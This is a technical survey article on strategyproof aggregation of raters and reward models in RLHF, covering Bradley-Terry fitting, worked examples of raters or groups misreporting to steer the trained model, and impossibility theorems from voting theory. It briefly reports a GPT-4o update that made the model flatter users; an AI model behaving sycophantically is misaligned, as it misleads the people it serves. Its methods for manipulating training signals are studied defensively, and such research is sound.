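# Strategyproof aggregation of several reward models or raters into one training signal

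## What is being combined, and what counts as a misreport?

Strategyproof aggregation belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules for people who may gain by hiding what they want. Each member of a group reports a judgement, and a fixed procedure turns the reports into one decision. The procedure is strategyproof when no member can get a decision they prefer by reporting something other than their true judgement. Economists developed the theory for elections, auctions and placing public facilities. It has recently become useful for training language models, because developers combine the judgements of many people, or the scores of several automatic judges, into a single training signal.

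A rater (also called a labeler, annotator or worker) is a person who judges a model's outputs. A reward model is a learned function that gives an output a numerical score. Much of the theory holds for both, and "evaluator" here means either one. An evaluator submits a report, which may differ from its true judgement. The aggregation rule turns all the reports into one training target or one trained model.

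### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' preferences between its responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

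When developers collect preferences, a rater usually sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer a scale running from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but developers often reduce the answer to a plain win or loss before training. To get from wins and losses to scores they assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

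$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the rater picks each one half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. A single label therefore carries almost no information about how strongly the rater prefers one response. Strength of preference shows up in how consistently many labels favor the same response.

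The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers tune its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected.

The last step treats the language model as a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. Training raises the average reward of those responses but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

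$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the new policy puts probability on responses that the starting model would rarely produce. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and a policy trained only to maximise its score can produce repetitive or nonsensical text. Most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

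The policy that solves this problem exactly has a simple form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Because of the exponential, an evaluator who changes the fitted reward slightly can change the model's behaviour a good deal. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a reward gap of 0.2 between two responses multiplies their relative odds by about 7.

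### Where the judgements meet

The simplest way to combine raters is to pool their comparisons into one dataset and fit one reward model, as if a single person had made all the choices. When raters disagree, this is also a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score. That score is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. If developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, they get the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes.

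Copeland and Borda can pick different winners. Suppose three raters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A beats each rival three to two, so Copeland picks A. B loses to A three to two but beats C unanimously, so its average support is 70% to A's 60%, and Borda picks B. Raters might think about this difference even if the developers who pool their labels may never have done so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule.

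Developers can also keep several reward models and combine their scores, most simply as a weighted sum. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) illustrates how much the weights matter. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with several other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it withdrew the update within days. The account does not mention any misreporting.

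The arithmetic used to combine rewards can also distort the training signal. *GDPO* (2026) examines a common training method that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its spread. If one pair of responses has total rewards of 0 and 1 and another pair has 0 and 2, both pairs end up with the same scores, so a response that satisfied two reward models gets no more credit than one that satisfied a single model. *GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them.

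Finally, developers can train separate policies and merge them. Some average the weights of specialised models. Others use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which one student model learns from several specialists on responses the student generates. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. When one developer trains all the specialists, no outside party submits a report that it could distort, which is probably why the research on incentives mostly concerns labels and reward models.

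### Who the evaluators are

When raters check whether a proof is correct, their disagreements are errors about a single fact, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to average those errors out. When they judge how blunt an assistant should be about religion, they may disagree because they value different things, and there is no fact for the majority to converge on. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. The proof-checkers supply evidence. Raters who settle a contested question can have authority, provided they represent the wider population and the designers agree to be bound by their answers. In the third role, raters extend the designers' own judgement to new cases. Standard RLHF ignores these distinctions and treats conflicting labels as noisy observations of one shared judgement.

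How a dishonest report can be detected depends on whether raters are reporting facts or values. If the question is factual, the designers can sometimes check the answer or compare raters with one another. If raters are reporting their own values, a false report looks the same as a sincere report from someone with different values. Coyne points out that agreement between raters is the wrong test when values differ, because a representative pool ought to disagree.

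Groups can also submit whole reward models. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine the departments of a company, or hospitals in one city with different specialities, sharing the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports its reward model and its number of members. The provider then trains the policy that maximises the sum of the groups' expected rewards, weighted by group size, minus a drift penalty. A group can shape its report far more than a rater can, because it sets the score of every possible response. Sun and colleagues require non-negative scores that either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1, which at least stops a group from gaining influence by multiplying all its scores by a thousand.

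### Two reasons to report something else

An evaluator may want to steer the trained model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, in which raters care which policy training produces and may misreport, for example to reinforce a narrative they favour.

Other raters do not care about the model and want to be paid for little effort. Developers buy preference data, often through vendors who manage the workforce, and Lambert estimates that collecting it well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A rater paid a fixed amount per comparison can click at random or always pick the longer response, and nobody can detect this from a single label.

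These motives need different remedies. Designers can counter steering by choosing an aggregation rule under which misreporting does not help, such as a median, certain forms of voting, or following one rater drawn by lot. They can also charge evaluators for the effect their reports have on everyone else. To counter idleness, designers pay raters according to how their reports relate statistically to other raters' reports, which is the idea behind peer prediction.

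Strategyproof rules and payments for accuracy address different motives. A rater who doesn't care about the trained model gains nothing by lying under a median, but gains nothing by being honest either, so a strategyproof rule gives them no reason not to click at random. A few cents per accurate label will not deter a company that wants the model to recommend its products. Some papers consider both motives together. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls a mechanism truthful if honest workers end up with more long-term "influence or payment" than they would by misreporting. A worker who wants only influence or only payment will respond only to a mechanism that offers the one they want.

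### Formal definitions of truthfulness

Let $k$ evaluators have true judgements $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, and let $f$ be the aggregation rule, which takes everyone's reports and returns a policy. Write $u_i(\pi)$ for evaluator $i$'s utility from policy $\pi$: the average reward of the policy's responses, scored by $i$'s true reward function. Social welfare is the average of these utilities,

$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i(\pi),$$

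though some papers use a sum or a weighted sum. The approximation ratio of a rule is the welfare it achieves divided by the best achievable welfare.

Write $\tilde\theta_i$ for a false report by $i$ and $\tilde\theta_{-i}$ for whatever the others submit, honest or not. The rule is strategyproof if

$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i, \tilde\theta_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(\tilde\theta_i, \tilde\theta_{-i})\big)$$

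for every evaluator, every true judgement, every false report and every set of reports by the others. Economists also call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Where chance enters, through noisy labels or a random draw, the utilities are expected values, and where the mechanism charges money, each side has the evaluator's payment subtracted. The condition is demanding because it covers every set of reports by the others. An evaluator never has to guess what anyone else will do.

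A rule is approximately strategyproof, with slack $\varepsilon$, if the inequality holds after subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the right-hand side, so that no one can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by misreporting. How reassuring this is depends on how $\varepsilon$ compares with the effort of finding a profitable misreport.

A truthful equilibrium is a weaker requirement than strategyproofness, because the inequality has to hold only when the others are honest. It does not guarantee that honesty is the best choice for a rater who suspects that colleagues are misreporting, and it does not rule out another equilibrium in which, say, everybody picks the left-hand response.

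Group strategyproofness goes the other way and covers coalitions. No set of evaluators $S$ may have a joint misreport $\tilde\theta_S$ such that

$$u_i\big(f(\tilde\theta_S, \tilde\theta_{-S})\big) \;>\; u_i\big(f(\theta_S, \tilde\theta_{-S})\big) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

With a coalition of one, this is ordinary strategyproofness. An impossibility theorem from voting theory implies that even ordinary strategyproof rules can do very badly on welfare without payments or some restriction on preferences and outcomes.

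### Mistakes, sabotage and lies

Not every wrong label is a misreport. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest rater facing a reward gap of 1 picks the worse response 27% of the time. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists habit, fatigue and context, alongside strategic behaviour, as reasons why a choice may not reveal a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no settled preference. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A rater with no opinion has no true judgement to report, although better incentives may persuade a rater to think harder.

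Sabotage is a separate problem from strategic misreporting. Research on corrupted feedback assumes that an attacker controls some fraction of the samples, and the question is how well training can work whatever the attacker does with them. The attacker's preferences play no part, so the defence has to rely on the remaining data being clean. Strategic analysis instead assumes that any evaluator may misreport, but only when they benefit from it.

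Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that rewards are linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle$, where $\phi$ is a known list of numerical features of the prompt and response and $\theta$ holds the weights the rater puts on them. An honest rater's labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model with the true weights $\theta_i^*$. A misreporting rater picks false weights $\tilde\theta_i$ and draws labels for the same comparisons from the Bradley-Terry model with those weights. The rule is strategyproof if, averaged over the draws, the rater does at least as well by sampling with the true weights as with any false ones.

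Kleine Buening and colleagues decided against letting raters inspect their labels and flip the ones they dislike, though this might seem more natural, because it would blur the line between manipulation and the correction of noise. Suppose a rater favours the politer response by a gap of 1 in each of 100 similar comparisons. Honest sampling yields about 27 labels for the ruder response. If she flips those 27, every label names the response she really prefers, so in one sense she has only corrected her slips. But under the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent labels imply a stronger preference, so the fitted gap will now be far larger than 1. Whether she is lying or correcting errors has no good answer at the level of single labels. It does at the level of weights, because her labels now resemble those of someone with a much stronger preference, and the only question is whether exaggerating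 benefits her.

The definition omits some misreports that a real rater can make, so the guarantee does not cover them. For example, a rater can answer honestly on all but a few chosen prompts, a pattern of labels that no set of weights would be likely to generate.

Other work avoids the difficulty by assuming that preferences have already been estimated. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), each person reports a vector of weights directly, just as each group in Sun and colleagues reports a finished reward model. A rule that receives such reports can be exactly strategyproof. When the rule has to infer the weights from a finite number of noisy labels, estimation error alone can create small incentives to misreport, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove only approximate strategyproofness for their method.

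## What can one evaluator gain by misreporting?

A single rater can profit from a false report even when the developer has enough data to know every rater's reported weights exactly and trains the policy with the highest total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with two raters and two possible responses. Suppose the first feature of a response is brevity and the second is politeness. Rater 1 has true weights (1, 0), so she cares only about brevity. Rater 2 has true weights (0, 1) and cares only about politeness. Response $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2). Response $b$ is briefer but not at all polite, with features (3/4, 0).

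If both raters report honestly, the total reward is 1 for $a$ (1/2 from each rater) and 3/4 for $b$ (all from rater 1), so the developer trains the model to give $a$. Now suppose rater 1 reports (1, −1), as if she disliked politeness. Her reported reward for $a$ drops to 0, so the total for $a$ falls to 1/2. The total for $b$ is still 3/4, so the developer trains the model to give $b$ instead. Rater 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

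Her false weights are larger overall than her true ones, but rescaling every report to a vector of length 1 would not prevent the lie here. The false report would become about (0.71, −0.71), and $b$ would still win by 0.53 to 0.50, because her invented dislike of politeness is enough to change the result without the larger weights.

In this example, an evaluator manipulates Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024. When data are scarce, the method picks the policy with the highest total reward under the least favourable estimates that fit the labels. Using pessimistic estimates does not protect it against lying, because with enough data it maximises the sum of the estimated rewards.

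### How much damage one rater can do

Rater 1 gained 1/4, and rater 2 lost 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which the rater who lies gains almost nothing and nearly all of the welfare is lost. In a numerical version, ten raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each. An eleventh cares only about mentions of her employer, with a weight of 1, and nobody cares about length. Response $a$ scores 0.9999 on accuracy and 0 on the other two features. Response $b$ scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on employer mentions and 0.99995 on length.

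Honest reports give $a$ a total of 0.9999 and $b$ a total of 0.01. The eleventh rater then claims that she cares only about length, with a weight of 1. The apparent total for $b$ becomes 0.99995, just enough to win. Her own utility rises from 0 to 0.01, while the true total for all eleven raters falls from 0.9999 to 0.01. The trace can be arbitrarily small, so her lie can eliminate almost all of the total utility.

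This is a worst case that depends on the relative weights. The ten accuracy raters' combined weight exactly equals the most that one rater is allowed to claim. If each of them had a weight of 1, response $a$ would start with a total near 10, and no single report could overturn it. One dishonest rater among thousands therefore can't usually be expected to wreck a model, but the result does show that limiting a liar's gain doesn't limit the harm she can do. Even with a guarantee that nobody can gain more than 0.01 by lying, a rater who lies to gain 0.01 can destroy 99% of the welfare.

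### Pretending to be the worst-off

Some training methods, such as MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024), try to protect minorities by maximising the utility of the worst-off rater instead of the sum of all raters' utilities. This rewards a slightly different kind of misreporting.

This example uses the same two responses as the politeness example, but rater 2 now has weights (1/2, 1/2). Under honest reports, $a$ gives both raters 1/2, while $b$ gives 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2. The worse-off rater does better under $a$, so the developer trains for $a$. If rater 1 reports (1, −1), she appears to get 0 from $a$. The lowest apparent utility is then 0 under $a$ and 3/8 under $b$, so the developer switches to $b$, and rater 1 again ends up with 3/4.

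Kleine Buening and colleagues assume here that the policy gives one response every time. Letting the policy randomise reduces the gain from lying but doesn't remove it. The developer would mix the responses to equalise the two apparent utilities, so the model would give $b$ four times in seven. Rater 1 then gets 9/14, about 0.64, which is still better than 0.5. Rater 2, whom the method should have protected, drops from 0.5 to about 0.43.

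### Exaggeration under a drift penalty

In these examples the model flips from one response to another. Under the drift penalty the policy shifts gradually instead. Suppose group $i$ has $w_i$ members and reports the reward model $r_i$. The policy that maximises the size-weighted total reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

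This is the formula for a single reward model, with the weighted sum replacing the single reward. Every group's report enters the exponent, so a group can always make a response more likely by scoring it higher.

Take two groups of equal size and two responses that the starting model gives equally often, with $\beta = 0.5$ and each $w_i = 1$. Group 1's true rewards are (1, 0.5) and group 2's are (0.2, 1). The totals are 1.2 and 1.5, so the log-odds of the first response are (1.2 − 1.5)/0.5 = −0.6, and the model gives it 35% of the time. Group 1 can do better by reporting (1, 0), which makes its second choice look worthless. Group 2 can exaggerate in the same way by reporting (0, 1).

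| Group 1 reports | Group 2 reports | Chance of first response | Group 1's true utility | Group 2's true utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honestly | honestly | 35.4% | 0.677 | 0.717 | 1.394 |
| (1, 0) | honestly | 59.9% | 0.799 | 0.521 | 1.320 |
| honestly | (0, 1) | 26.9% | 0.634 | 0.785 | 1.419 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 50.0% | 0.750 | 0.600 | 1.350 |

Each group does better by exaggerating, whether or not the other group does. When both exaggerate, their reports cancel and the model stays where it started. Group 2 cares more about the choice than group 1 does (a gap of 0.8 against 0.5), and adding up rewards was supposed to take that into account. With two responses and strategic groups, the sum instead reflects only how many favor each response.

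The sum of utilities is highest when only group 2 lies, because its lie pushes the model further toward the response with the higher total reward. Training on honest reports stops earlier because the added penalty for drifting further would exceed the extra reward.

The penalty also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. With $\beta = 5$, group 1 gains only about 0.01 by reporting (1, 0). With $\beta = 0.1$, it gains about 0.42, because the misreport raises the model's probability of giving group 1's favourite from almost zero to 88%. But a heavy penalty is a poor defence, because it makes the model equally unresponsive to honest reports.

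### What a liar needs to know

Group 1 could have chosen its lie without knowing anything about group 2. Sun and colleagues prove that this is often true. Their theorems cover the same kind of training without payments and hold for many measures of drift besides the KL divergence.

A group that gives every response the same score doesn't care what the model does, so it can't gain by lying. If its scores differ and even its least favourite response scores above zero, it has a lie that beats honesty whatever the other groups report. When each group's scores must add up to 1, the group gains by moving a little of the score from its least favourite response to its favourite. When the highest score must equal 1, it gains by lowering the score of its least favourite.

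In the version where scores add up to 1, the lie makes the group's favourite response more likely and its least favourite less likely. The group hasn't changed its scores for the other responses, so their probabilities all rise or all fall together. Any probability they lose goes to the favourite, and any they gain comes from the least favourite. The group's average reward therefore rises in both cases, whatever the other groups report.

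This lie is impossible when the least favourite response already scores 0, because the group cannot push it any lower. The group may still gain by misreporting its scores for responses in the middle, but now it has to know in which direction to lie. Under a KL penalty, the effect on group $i$ of slightly raising its score for response $z$ has the same sign as

$$r_i(z) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_i(y)\big],$$

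where $\pi$ is the policy that honest reporting would produce. The group should overstate a middling response if it is better than what the model would give on average, and understate it if it is worse. That average depends on everyone else's reports.

For example, suppose a group's true scores for three responses are (1, 0.5, 0), with equal starting odds and $\beta = 0.5$. If two other groups of the same size both report (0, 0, 1), the model mostly gives the response the first group likes least, and that group's average reward is 0.135. The group can raise its average to 0.160 by reporting a middle score of 1, much as a voter might back a tolerable candidate to keep out a terrible one. But if there is only one other group and it reports (1, 0, 0), the model already gives the first group's favourite most of the time. The same lie then lowers the first group's average from 0.960 to 0.925,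 and the group would do better to report a middle score of 0. In an early version of their paper, Sun and colleagues called honesty a strictly dominated strategy under a wide range of training rules. The version they published in 2025 says more weakly that honesty is suboptimal "under most circumstances", which fits this example better.

A developer could therefore make lying harder by rescaling every reward model so that its scores run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. But rescaling discards the same information that lying would have destroyed. In the two-response example, it turns the honest reports into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is what the groups would have submitted if they had both lied. With more than two responses, the remaining guess may also not be very hard, because a group could estimate the model's average reward by scoring some samples from an earlier version.

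When raters' labels are pooled, fitting a reward model amounts to a Borda count, and raters don't need even that estimate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rater's utility then splits into a part that depends only on their own report and a part they cannot affect. As long as labels are noisy, a rater can gain by overstating how strongly they feel, for example by flipping their own inconsistent labels.

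### Misreporting with trained models

Sun and colleagues tested such lies on Llama-2 7B, an open-weight language model released by Meta in 2023. They set up two games, each with two groups. In the first, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a funny one. In the second, the model summarised Reddit posts, and the groups' reward models scored the summary's faithfulness and its overall quality. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

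One group misreported while the other stayed honest. In some runs it exaggerated its size, claiming $\alpha$ times as many members as it had. In others it gave its true size but reported the reward model $\gamma r_1 + (1-\gamma) r_2$, where $r_1$ is its own reward model and $r_2$ is the other group's. With $\gamma = 2$ this is $2r_1 - r_2$, so the group pretends to dislike whatever the other group likes, just as rater 1 pretended to dislike politeness. Unlike exaggerating its size, this lie requires the group to know the other group's reward model. Before any payments, the misreporting group valued the resulting model more as $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ increased.

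Sun and colleagues simulated games among three groups, using published scores of models trained for several goals. The groups wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and had 4, 5 and 3 members. Each group's valuation could range from 0 to its number of members. With honest reports, the helpfulness group's valuation was 1.05. Claiming one and a half times its true size changed nothing, but claiming double raised its valuation to 3.54, and claiming triple raised it to 4.00, the maximum. The total for all three groups fell from 6.94 with honest reports to 4.68 when the group claimed double and 4.00 when it claimed triple, which left the other two groups with valuations of 0.

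The smaller lie was useless because of a shortcut Sun and colleagues took to reduce computation. Rather than train a new model for every set of reports, they combined models trained on single rewards into a limited set of hybrids and picked the best one. They used the same shortcut for Llama-2. A modest lie may not change which hybrid is picked. The theorems assume that training can reach any policy, in which case even a tiny exaggeration benefits the liar. With a limited set of hybrids, a liar has to exaggerate enough to change the choice, and a large exaggeration may be easier to spot.

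Misreporting a reward model also helped a group only past a threshold. With groups of 3, 1 and 4 members, the helpfulness group got 0.79 whether it reported honestly or used $\gamma = 1.5$. At $\gamma = 2$ it got 2.66, and the total fell from 5.37 to 3.54.

How much a group can gain by misreporting depends on how far the honest outcome is from the one it wants. When the groups had 3, 2 and 1 members, the largest, which valued helpfulness, got 2.66 out of 3 by reporting honestly. Doubling its claimed size gave it the full 3.00 and reduced the total only from 3.08 to 3.00. Shared preferences also limited the loss in the total. In one game, two groups valued different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness, while a third valued humour. One of the first two raised its valuation from 1.03 to 1.60 by doubling its claimed size, and the total fell by a tenth.

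A group can get around the normalisation of reward models by overstating its size, because claiming twice as many members affects training in the same way as doubling every score. A provider can prevent this if it can check membership lists. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a weaker safeguard, an axiom under which a group's true share of the population limits how much it can gain by manipulation.

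## Can any rule without payments rule out misreporting?

Rescaling scores and checking membership lists each prevent one kind of misreporting. A strategyproof rule would prevent every kind, but two theorems from the 1970s show that few such rules exist without payments. Both theorems concern voting, in which people submit rankings and a rule picks a winner, and they apply to feedback training with little change.

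### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose raters may hold any ranking of the possible responses, and a rule collects a ranking from each rater and picks one response without using chance. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that such a rule can be strategyproof only if one fixed rater always gets her favourite among the responses that can win, or if no more than two responses can ever win. Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

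With two responses, a majority vote is strategyproof, because a rater who votes against her own preference can only help the response she likes less. A third response makes strategyproofness harder to guarantee. Once the others have reported, the responses a rater can bring about through her own report form a menu, and the rule is strategyproof only if an honest report always gets her the response she likes best on that menu.

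Suppose two raters rank three responses, A, B and C, and the rule picks any response both put first. Suppose also that rater 1 truthfully reports A above B above C, and that rater 2 can then get only A or C, depending on her report. If her true ranking is B, C, A, she gets C. But C is rater 1's last choice, so he would do better to put B first, since both raters would then have B at the top and B would win. A strategyproof rule therefore cannot limit rater 2 to A and C. Similar arguments show that it cannot limit her to A and B, so she can get either only A or any of the three. Rater 1 decides the outcome in the first case and rater 2 in the second, and a little more work shows that the same rater decides every time.

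### Adding chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether a lottery could do better. Raters compare lotteries by expected utility, and honesty must be best for every set of numerical utilities consistent with a rater's ranking. Gibbard gives three examples of rules that meet this condition, and calls them unattractive. The first draws one ballot at random and picks its top response. The second draws two responses at random and holds a majority vote between them. The third tosses a coin to choose between the first two rules. Raters can't influence the draws, and afterward either one rater decides or only two responses remain, so misreporting doesn't help.

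Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either a single rater has all the influence or only two responses can win.

A rater who is almost indifferent between two adjacent responses in her ranking loses almost nothing by swapping them on her ballot. If the swap changed the chance that a third response is chosen, a rater with suitable utilities would gain either by making the swap or by undoing it. Under a strategyproof rule, a swap can therefore only move probability between the two adjacent responses, so the rule can respond very little to how one rater's ranking fits with everyone else's.

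If there are at least three responses and the rule must never pick one that every rater ranks below the same alternative, the two-response rules fail too. Only random dictatorship remains. It draws a rater with fixed probabilities and picks that rater's favourite response.

### From voting to feedback training

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a feedback-training problem. There is one prompt, and each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so a rater's weights are her rewards for the responses. She gives her first choice a reward of 1, her second $1-\delta$ for a tiny $\delta$, and the rest rewards near zero, in the order of her ranking. A strategyproof training method that always outputs a single response would therefore be a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

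If the method always follows rater 1, it can choose a response with a total reward of 1 when another has a total of almost $k$. This can happen when the other $k-1$ raters all rank rater 1's favourite last and her second choice first. If the method can instead choose only between two fixed responses, the raters may all consider both nearly worthless.

In the example for policies that randomise, each rater has a private favourite that nobody else cares for, and all the raters share a second choice that they like almost as much. With ten raters, the shared choice has an average reward close to 1. Following a randomly drawn rater gives an average of 0.1, because each favourite pleases only one of the ten. Choosing between two responses drawn in advance doesn't help, because the example includes many possible compromises and the pair will rarely contain the one the raters share.

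Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, for any strategyproof method with policy $\hat\pi$, there are cases in which

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \ge \frac{k-1}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)} \le \frac{1}{k},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest welfare. More labels do not help, since the argument already assumes that the method knows every reported weight.

Their proof for randomised policies has a gap. It considers only dictatorships and two-response rules, but a rule can depend on one rater alone without always picking her favourite. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, mention a rule that picks each of one rater's top two choices half the time. If the rule draws that rater at random, it picks the shared second choice half the time and achieves about 55% of the best possible welfare with ten raters.

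A change to the example closes this gap for rules based on rankings. If each rater has two private favourites and ranks the compromise third, the same rule falls back to 10%. More generally, suppose a strategyproof rule uses only the ballot of the rater it draws and treats all responses alike. It cannot give her hundredth choice a better chance than any of the 99 above it, because she would then gain by swapping the two on her ballot. Her hundredth choice therefore has at most a 1% chance, and placing the compromise further down the list can make its chance as small as we like.

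Training methods can also use the size of rewards, which rankings leave out. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the theorem to procedures in which each person has finitely many possible reports, so it doesn't cover numerical scores that can take infinitely many values. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen described identifying all strategyproof rules for scores as an open problem.

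The ceiling of $1/k$ on the approximation ratio does not depend on solving it. Suppose ten raters each value a different response and consider all the others worthless. Under a strategyproof rule, the chance that a rater's response is chosen can't depend on how large a reward she reports for it, or she would report whatever size raised that chance the most. The ten chances add up to at most 1, so at least one rater's response has a 10% chance or less of being chosen. If that rater's reward is 1 and the others' rewards are 0.001, the rule achieves at most about a tenth of the best possible welfare. This argument applies to every strategyproof rule, randomized or not. It does not establish the loss of $(k-1)/k$, though, because the best average reward here is only 0.1.

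### Few responses and many raters

The ceiling looks alarming for a developer with thousands of raters, so it is worth checking when a simple rule can beat it. Assume that all rewards are non-negative, and let $a^*$ be the response with the highest total. Draw one of the $k$ raters with equal probability and train for her favourite, $a_i$. The expected total reward is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_j(a_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i(a_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i(a^*).$$

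The first step drops the value that the other raters get from the drawn rater's favourite. The second holds because each rater likes her favourite at least as much as $a^*$. The last expression is the best total divided by $k$, so random dictatorship always achieves a ratio of at least $1/k$. No strategyproof rule can guarantee a higher ratio for every number of responses.

Now ignore the raters and choose uniformly among $m$ responses. The expected total is

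$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\sum_{j} r_j(a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_j r_j(a^*),$$

because $a^*$ is one of the responses and the others contribute nothing negative. Nobody can manipulate a rule that ignores reports. With 1,000 raters and three responses, it guarantees a third of the best welfare, far above a thousandth. The $1/k$ ceiling therefore applies only when there are at least as many responses as raters.

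With fewer responses, the argument about reward sizes gives a ceiling of $1/m$ instead. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) also gives $1/m$ as the best possible ratio when rewards can be any non-negative numbers and the rule can neither charge raters nor verify their reports. By this measure, no such rule does better than ignoring all feedback, which is more a reason to distrust the measure than to ignore raters.

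The $1/k$ ceiling applies in full when raters choose among all the texts a model could write, because $m$ is then extremely large, but it does not apply when 1,000 raters decide whether the model should refuse a type of request, answer it, or answer with a warning.

Rescaling also helps when there are few responses. If every rater's scores run from 0 to 1 and there are two responses, each response's total reward is its number of supporters, so majority vote is both strategyproof and optimal. For three responses and many raters, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that the best strategyproof rule based on rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1% of the best welfare. A rule that also uses scores guarantees more than 66%.

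The guarantees fall as the number of responses, $m$, grows. For large $m$, the best rule that Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found picks at random from all the responses with probability 3/4. Otherwise, it picks a rater at random and then picks at random from that rater's top $\sqrt{m}$ responses. This rule guarantees a ratio of $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$, or about 0.04% for 10,000 responses. With enough raters, no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee a ratio above a constant times $m^{-2/3}$.

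### Combining rankings into a ranking

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that asking for a full ranking instead of a single winner does not help much, even though a ranking has more room for compromise. The result is relevant here because a fitted reward model ranks all the responses.

Lederer assumes that a rater prefers rankings closer to her own in Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. If her true ranking is A, B, C, she prefers B, A, C (distance 1) to C, A, B (distance 2). A rule is strategyproof if no rater can bring the output closer to her true ranking by submitting a false one.

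Lederer also requires anonymity, which means that the rule treats all raters alike, and unanimity, which means that if every rater ranks one response above another, so does the output. No rule has all three properties when there are at least five responses and an even number of raters, or when there are four responses and the number of raters is divisible by four.

The proof relies on a computer search. With two raters and five responses, there are 14,400 combinations of ballots and 120 possible output rankings. Lederer wrote the three requirements as one logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that no rule satisfies it. The solver did the same for four raters and four responses.

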